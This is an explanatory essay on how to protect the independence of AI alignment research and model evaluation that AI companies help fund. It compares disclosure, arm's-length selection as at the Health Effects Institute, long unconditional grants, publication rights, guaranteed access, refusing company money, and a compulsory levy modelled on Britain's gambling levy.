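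Short projects could mostly survive on that basis, but a doctorate could easily outlast the money, and a research group takes even longer to build. The work might be needed just as much after a fall in the share price, because people would keep using models already released, and a developer short of cash might cut its own safety staff. If the shares fell because AI had stopped improving, some of the research would become less urgent, but investors can also lose confidence in a company's profits while its models keep getting better.

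Funders can reduce the danger by selling shares. Tax is not much of an obstacle. UCLA Law's *Anthropic, OpenAI Tax-Exempt IPO Move to Stoke Congress’ Ire* explains that donors who give shares avoid the tax they would owe on the gain if they sold first. A charity can usually then sell the shares tax-free. If the funder in the example moved half of its AI holdings into unrelated assets before the crash, it would lose 24% instead of 48%, but it would also gain half as much if the shares doubled.

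A funder can reasonably keep its AI shares because they are likely to do well if AI advances quickly, which is also when alignment research may be most needed. The funder would then have the most money when it can do the most good. Economists call this mission hedging. It suits a foundation deciding how much to spend over 20 years, but it doesn't help a laboratory whose grant comes up for renewal in the year of a crash. A funder can address both needs by keeping shares for future projects and setting aside cash for those it has already promised to support. For a five-year project costing $2 million a year, it would set aside $10 million when the project starts.

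## Which safeguards protect research that companies help pay for?

Most of the safeguards in this section are meant to protect a laboratory when its funder dislikes what it finds. A cash reserve doesn't help with that problem, though it does protect the laboratory if the funder's shares collapse. A company can influence research in several ways, and no safeguard blocks them all. It can choose the topics and recipients, and it can control data, access and publication. Researchers may also be cautious because they are worried about future grants and jobs.

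### Disclosure

Disclosure means telling readers who paid, on what terms, and which researchers have ties to the payer. It takes almost no money or effort. In the FrontierMath case, disclosure would have let the mathematicians decide whether to write problems for OpenAI.

But disclosure leaves the company's influence in place and relies on readers to correct for it, which people do badly. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked volunteers to guess the value of the coins in a jar, with help from advisers who had seen the jar up close. Some advisers earned more if the guess was high. When the guessers knew this, the advisers exaggerated more, and their average suggestion rose from about $20 to about $24. The guessers discounted the advice, but not by enough. Scientists have reputations to protect, so they may behave better than advisers in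 a short experiment.

Disclosure questions can also miss conflicts of interest if they cover only current work. In December 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, a checklist for outside evaluators of AI. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that the checklist's question is whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work" for the company or its direct competitors. Someone who left the company last month, or is about to join it, can truthfully answer no. The journal *PNAS*, by contrast, asks authors about the previous 48 months.

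One of METR's evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic during the autumn assessment, but METR answered "no" to the checklist's employment question. Bak-Coleman's source is METR's own list of disclosures, which told readers more than the checklist required. A less scrupulous evaluator could complete the same checklist accurately without mentioning the job talks.

### The Health Effects Institute

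Under arm's-length selection, someone other than the company chooses who gets its money, as the National Science Foundation did with Amazon's. The Health Effects Institute (HEI) in Boston has done this since 1980 for a whole field, research on the health effects of air pollution, especially from vehicles. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) pays half of its core budget, and makers of vehicles and engines pay the other half, roughly in proportion to their sales. The EPA would base regulations on the research and the manufacturers would have to pay to comply, so each side wanted results that the other could not easily dismiss. HEI's first chairman was Archibald Cox, the former Watergate special prosecutor.

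HEI divides the work between two committees of scientists. The Research Committee chooses and oversees the studies. The Review Committee, whose members have no part in choosing studies, assesses each final report and publishes a commentary with it. HEI publishes the results of all the research it funds and takes no position on what the regulations should be. Sponsors can still influence what HEI studies, because it consults them on its five-year plans.

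Its best-known test was a dispute over fine particles. In 1993, researchers at Harvard reported that death rates were 26% higher in the most polluted of six American cities than in the least polluted, after adjusting for smoking and other risks. In 1995, a larger study using American Cancer Society data found a difference of 17%. The EPA relied on both studies when it set a limit on fine particles in 1997. Industry groups disputed the findings and demanded the raw data, but the researchers had promised participants confidentiality.

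Harvard and the American Cancer Society gave the data to a new team chosen by HEI and led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa. In 2000 the team reported differences of 28% and 18%, very close to the original figures. It also found that the effect was weaker among better-educated people and that sulphur dioxide might account for part of it.

HEI has also published corrections that suited industry. In 2002, scientists it funded discovered that a default setting in their software had made them overestimate the short-term effect of particles on deaths in 90 American cities. Their estimate of the rise in deaths for each additional 10 micrograms of particles per cubic metre fell from 0.41% to 0.27%, or to 0.21% with a different statistical method.

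The institute has critics on both sides. James Enstrom, an epidemiologist, argued in 2017 that Krewski's team should have used other pollution measurements. When he used them, he found no significant effect on deaths. Krewski and several colleagues replied that Enstrom's analysis had serious flaws. Some members of Congress objected to regulations based on data the public couldn't see, and in 2013 a House committee subpoenaed the EPA for the data.

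People who want stricter regulation complain instead about delay. In 1999, an HEI panel concluded that studies of railway workers were not good enough to calculate the risk of lung cancer from everyday exposure to diesel fumes. It took until 2015 for another panel to find that newer studies, of miners and lorry drivers, could support such a calculation. Both conclusions may have been correct, but manufacturers gain from every year in which the evidence is not good enough.

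HEI has a second group of experts review results in public, which is a good model for alignment research and something the Alignment Project lacks. HEI is also cheap, since the EPA's share was about $5 million a year in the 2010s. Its independence is harder to copy when the research needs a company's help, as work on unreleased models does.

### Long grants without conditions

A company can also put pressure on a programme by threatening to stop paying. Suppose it promises £5 million in five equal yearly instalments. If the researchers embarrass it after the first payment, it can withhold the remaining £4 million. If it instead pays the full amount at the start into a fund that others control, it can withhold only its next gift. A ban on earmarking also stops the company from moving its money towards topics less likely to embarrass it.

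The drawback is that the contributor can't easily stop paying for poor work, so somebody else has to monitor it. Some evidence suggests that long grants don't make researchers complacent. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared biologists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute supported for five years or more with similar scientists on shorter government grants. The first group produced highly cited papers at a much higher rate. The institute also gave them more money and prestige, so the length of the support may not explain all the difference.

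Company programmes in AI have been less durable. OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted ten months, shorter than its student fellowships were meant to last. The Alignment Project's grants normally last no more than two years, and UK AISI pays them in arrears.

### Freedom to publish

In the late 1980s, the maker of a leading thyroid drug funded a study in which Betty Dong of the University of California, San Francisco, compared the drug with cheaper versions. She found that they were equivalent. Her contract prohibited publication without the company's consent, and in January 1995 she withdrew her accepted paper from *JAMA* after the company threatened legal action. The journal published it in 1997. Dong had chosen her methods and reached her own conclusion, but patients benefited little from that independence while the paper remained unpublished.

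A guaranteed right to publish prevents a sponsor from suppressing results. University contracts often let a sponsor comment on a draft and delay it for one to three months, for example to file a patent, but leave the final decision to the researchers. An alignment programme could allow the same delay so that a developer can repair a dangerous fault. The company gives up some control over bad news, and if it objects to the guarantee, researchers learn before they start that it may want to keep that control.

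The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* would also let companies redact reports, but only for a limited time and to protect critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy and public safety. The Forum published the open letter on 18 September 2026. Signatories include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell.

Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's conclusions in October, as Boero reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). But it kept the right to redact evidence, so readers of METR's November assessment could see the conclusions but not most of the reasons for them.

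HEI's solution to the particle dispute could help here. A second team, chosen by neither METR nor Anthropic, could examine the unredacted evidence and report whether it supports the conclusions. Anthropic would have to trust a few more people with its secrets but would not have to reveal them to competitors.

A right to publish doesn't help if researchers choose not to write up a study, but registering studies in advance at least leaves a record of them. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin, in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (2015), examined large heart trials funded by the American government. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a benefit. After 2000, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance, two of 25 did. Other things changed in those years too, but registration makes it harder to pick the most flattering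 result afterwards. It would work best for tests of models, because theorists can't usefully register a proof they haven't found.

### Access that a company cannot withdraw

Outside evaluators often get limited access to a model, little information about it and little time, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026). The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what this means in practice, so a developer can give an evaluator satisfactory access one year and much less the next.

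The AI Evaluator Forum wants evaluators to have the same access as a company's highly privileged employees, to speak directly to its board, and to be protected from retaliation, including lawsuits. Companies can decline these requests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reviewed OpenAI's agreements of 16 November with four outside assessors. Mowshowitz thought the assessors were good choices but found that the agreements fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

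A law can give evaluators access that doesn't depend on a company's goodwill. Bak-Coleman notes that embedding evaluators in AI companies would resemble the use of resident inspectors at American nuclear plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission employs these inspectors, and the law requires plant operators to admit them. The commission moves them to another site after several years so that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect. It recovers most of its budget from fees on the industry, but this money is less of a threat to independence because operators can't refuse to pay after a bad inspection.

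AI has no safeguards this strong. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance, from time-limited audits of a single system to continuous checks designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. It notes that even the best current assessments lack features standard in older industries, such as auditors who draw extensively on non-public information. In the United States, the proposed FRONTIER Act would have outside experts judge whether AI companies' safety plans keep catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds, according to Fortune (2026).

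These proposals are mostly for evaluators. An alignment researcher at a university might need something simpler, such as a contract that keeps one version of a model available until the study is finished and someone else has repeated it. The developer would have to pay to keep an old model running and would face a greater risk of leaks. Such a contract would be unnecessary if the model's weights were open.

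### Refusing company money

METR has never accepted funding from AI companies. It also rejects donations made or directed by employees of frontier developers, which keeps companies from funding it through their staff. Its income comes from foundations, individual donors and AISI, with a small part from a contract with the European AI Office. METR's conflict-of-interest policy commits it to reducing conflicts where it can and disclosing the rest in its reports.

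METR makes one large exception for what it calls "significant free tokens" from the companies, which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. If a company took them away, METR would have to pay for tokens or do less of this work. The rule against employees' donations also doesn't cover foundations that hold AI shares.

Other evaluators think refusing payment is a mistake. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be paid fairly and that the field should model itself on larger, established industries. In financial auditing, one such industry, companies pay their own auditors. But in 2000, the year before it collapsed in an accounting scandal, Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. American law now bars auditors from selling most consulting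 services to the companies they audit.

Similarly, the AI EvaluatorForum permits AI companies to pay their evaluators, provided the amount does not depend on what the evaluators find. It also holds that the companies should not own or govern their evaluators, or have other significant business with them.

On the same day the Forum published its letter, Anthropic announced an arrangement that appears to breach the last condition. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic would pay the consultancy Accenture to test its models and safeguards, and that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product. Anthropic itself said the money should come from a pooled fund or from government, but that neither existed yet.

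An evaluator's ties to a competitor can also create a conflict of interest. Anthropic invested in the research company Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI chose Goodfire as one of its four assessors in November 2026. Bak-Coleman notes that AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose any stake Anthropic still holds, but would not prevent a competitor from controlling an evaluator. Two American heart associations are stricter with their medical guidelines, letting an expert with ties to the maker of a rival product join the discussion but not vote.

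Refusing company money is easiest for researchers who can find funding elsewhere. Luke Stark, a researcher at Western University in Canada, turned down a $60,000 award from Google in 2021 to protest its treatment of two AI ethics researchers. Consumer Reports, an American non-profit, goes further by buying the products it tests in ordinary shops, so that manufacturers can't supply special ones. AI testers could similarly pay for queries under another name, though this would work only for public models.

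### The British gambling levy

A levy makes companies pay for research without letting them choose where the money goes. Britain adopted one for gambling in April 2025, after years of relying on donations. Gambling companies' licences had required them to contribute to research, education and treatment, but had not specified how much, and some gave as little as £1. The amounts varied from year to year, which made it hard to plan services. Many researchers also avoided the money because of where it came from, and NHS England stopped taking it in 2022 after patients and doctors objected. In *High Stakes* (2023), its plan for gambling reform, the British government judged that the voluntary system could not provide enough funding that was both predictable and independent.

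Companies now pay a percentage of their gross gambling yield, which is the money customers stake minus what they win back.

| Type of gambling | Levy rate |
|---|---|
| Online gambling | 1.1% |
| Casinos and betting shops | 0.5% |
| Smaller categories, including bingo halls, arcades and society lotteries | 0.1% or 0.2% |

The government expected the gambling levy to raise about £100 million a year. Half goes to treatment, mainly through the NHS, and 30% to prevention. The remaining 20%, or about £20 million, goes to research through UK Research and Innovation, the country's main public research funder. The Gambling Commission collects the levy, and the companies have no say in which researchers get the research money.

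It is too early to know whether the levy has changed what researchers find. It shares a weakness with donations, because research income still rises and falls with the amount people lose at gambling. Companies can't choose the recipients, but they can lobby ministers over the levy's rates and purposes.

### A levy or a fixed share for AI

A levy on AI companies would solve the public-good problem, because no company could leave its rivals to pay. The levy could be small. OpenAI's revenue was $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, so at the online gambling rate of 1.1%, it would have owed about $63 million for the quarter. If a fifth of that went to alignment research, OpenAI alone would provide about $50 million a year, more than the Alignment Project's whole budget.

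Yoshua Bengio and colleagues made a much larger proposal in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), calling on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least one-third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. A third of OpenAI's 2025 research and development budget would have been $6.4 billion, more than three times what Manifund expects foundations and donor funds to give to all AI safety work in 2026.

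A company could meet the one-third target entirely with its own staff, which might make its models safer but would not support independent research. A levy would probably raise far less money, but people outside the company would decide how to spend it.

Most of the more recent proposals are less demanding than a compulsory levy. An article in Tech Policy Press recommends that frontier developers pool money in an AI Assessment Fund, with the Frontier Model Forum arranging the first contributions. The Forum's small AI Safety Fund is a poor precedent. The NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, favours more federal support for independent auditing, including computing resources and help getting access to systems. Supporters of a levy can cite Anthropic's statement about Accenture, in which the company itself admits that direct payment is second best.

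Cost is a serious objection to the one-third share but a weak one to a levy of about 1%. There are too few qualified researchers to absorb billions more in a year, so much of the money might go to poor work. But companies would owe a levy on revenue even in years when they lose money, as OpenAI did in 2025. The levy would also miss a laboratory that trains powerful models but sells nothing.

A bigger problem with the fixed share is defining safety work. Reinforcement learning from human feedback made models both safer and easier to sell, so a company could count much of its product development as safety work. Collecting a levy avoids this problem because tax officials need to know only a company's revenue. The public body that distributes the money would still have to decide what counts as alignment research, but it would have no product development of its own to relabel as safety work.

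Both would be difficult to enforce. A gambling company that doesn't pay can lose its licence, but AI developers in Britain don't need one. Britain already collects a 2% tax on the British revenues of large search engines, social media services and online marketplaces, so a levy on foreign technology companies is practical. But that tax has brought threats of American tariffs, and an AI levy would fall mostly on American companies.

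### The safeguards compared

In the table, "exposes" means that a safeguard lets readers see the company's influence but doesn't remove it. The last column covers only the Alignment Project's published rules, so a private agreement with a contributor or grantee could contain more rules.

| Safeguard | Choice of topics | Choice of recipients | Data and access | Publication | Caution about the future | In the Alignment Project's published rules? |
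|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Exposes | Exposes | Exposes | Exposes | No | Partly: AISI names the partners but not all amounts, and grantees declare other funding |
| Arm's-length selection | Partly | Blocks | No | No | Partly | Partly: a separate panel assesses proposals, but every funder may score them |
| Long grants without earmarking | Blocks | Partly | No | No | Partly | No: funders can earmark, and projects normally last up to two years |
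| Guaranteed freedom to publish | No | No | No | Blocks | Partly | No: AISI expected to decide restrictions case by case |
| Access a company can't withdraw | No | No | Blocks | No | Partly | No |
| Refusing company money | Blocks | Blocks | No | Partly | Partly | No: companies contribute cash and computing |
| Compulsory levy that a public body distributes | Blocks | Blocks | No | Partly | Partly | No: contributions are voluntary |
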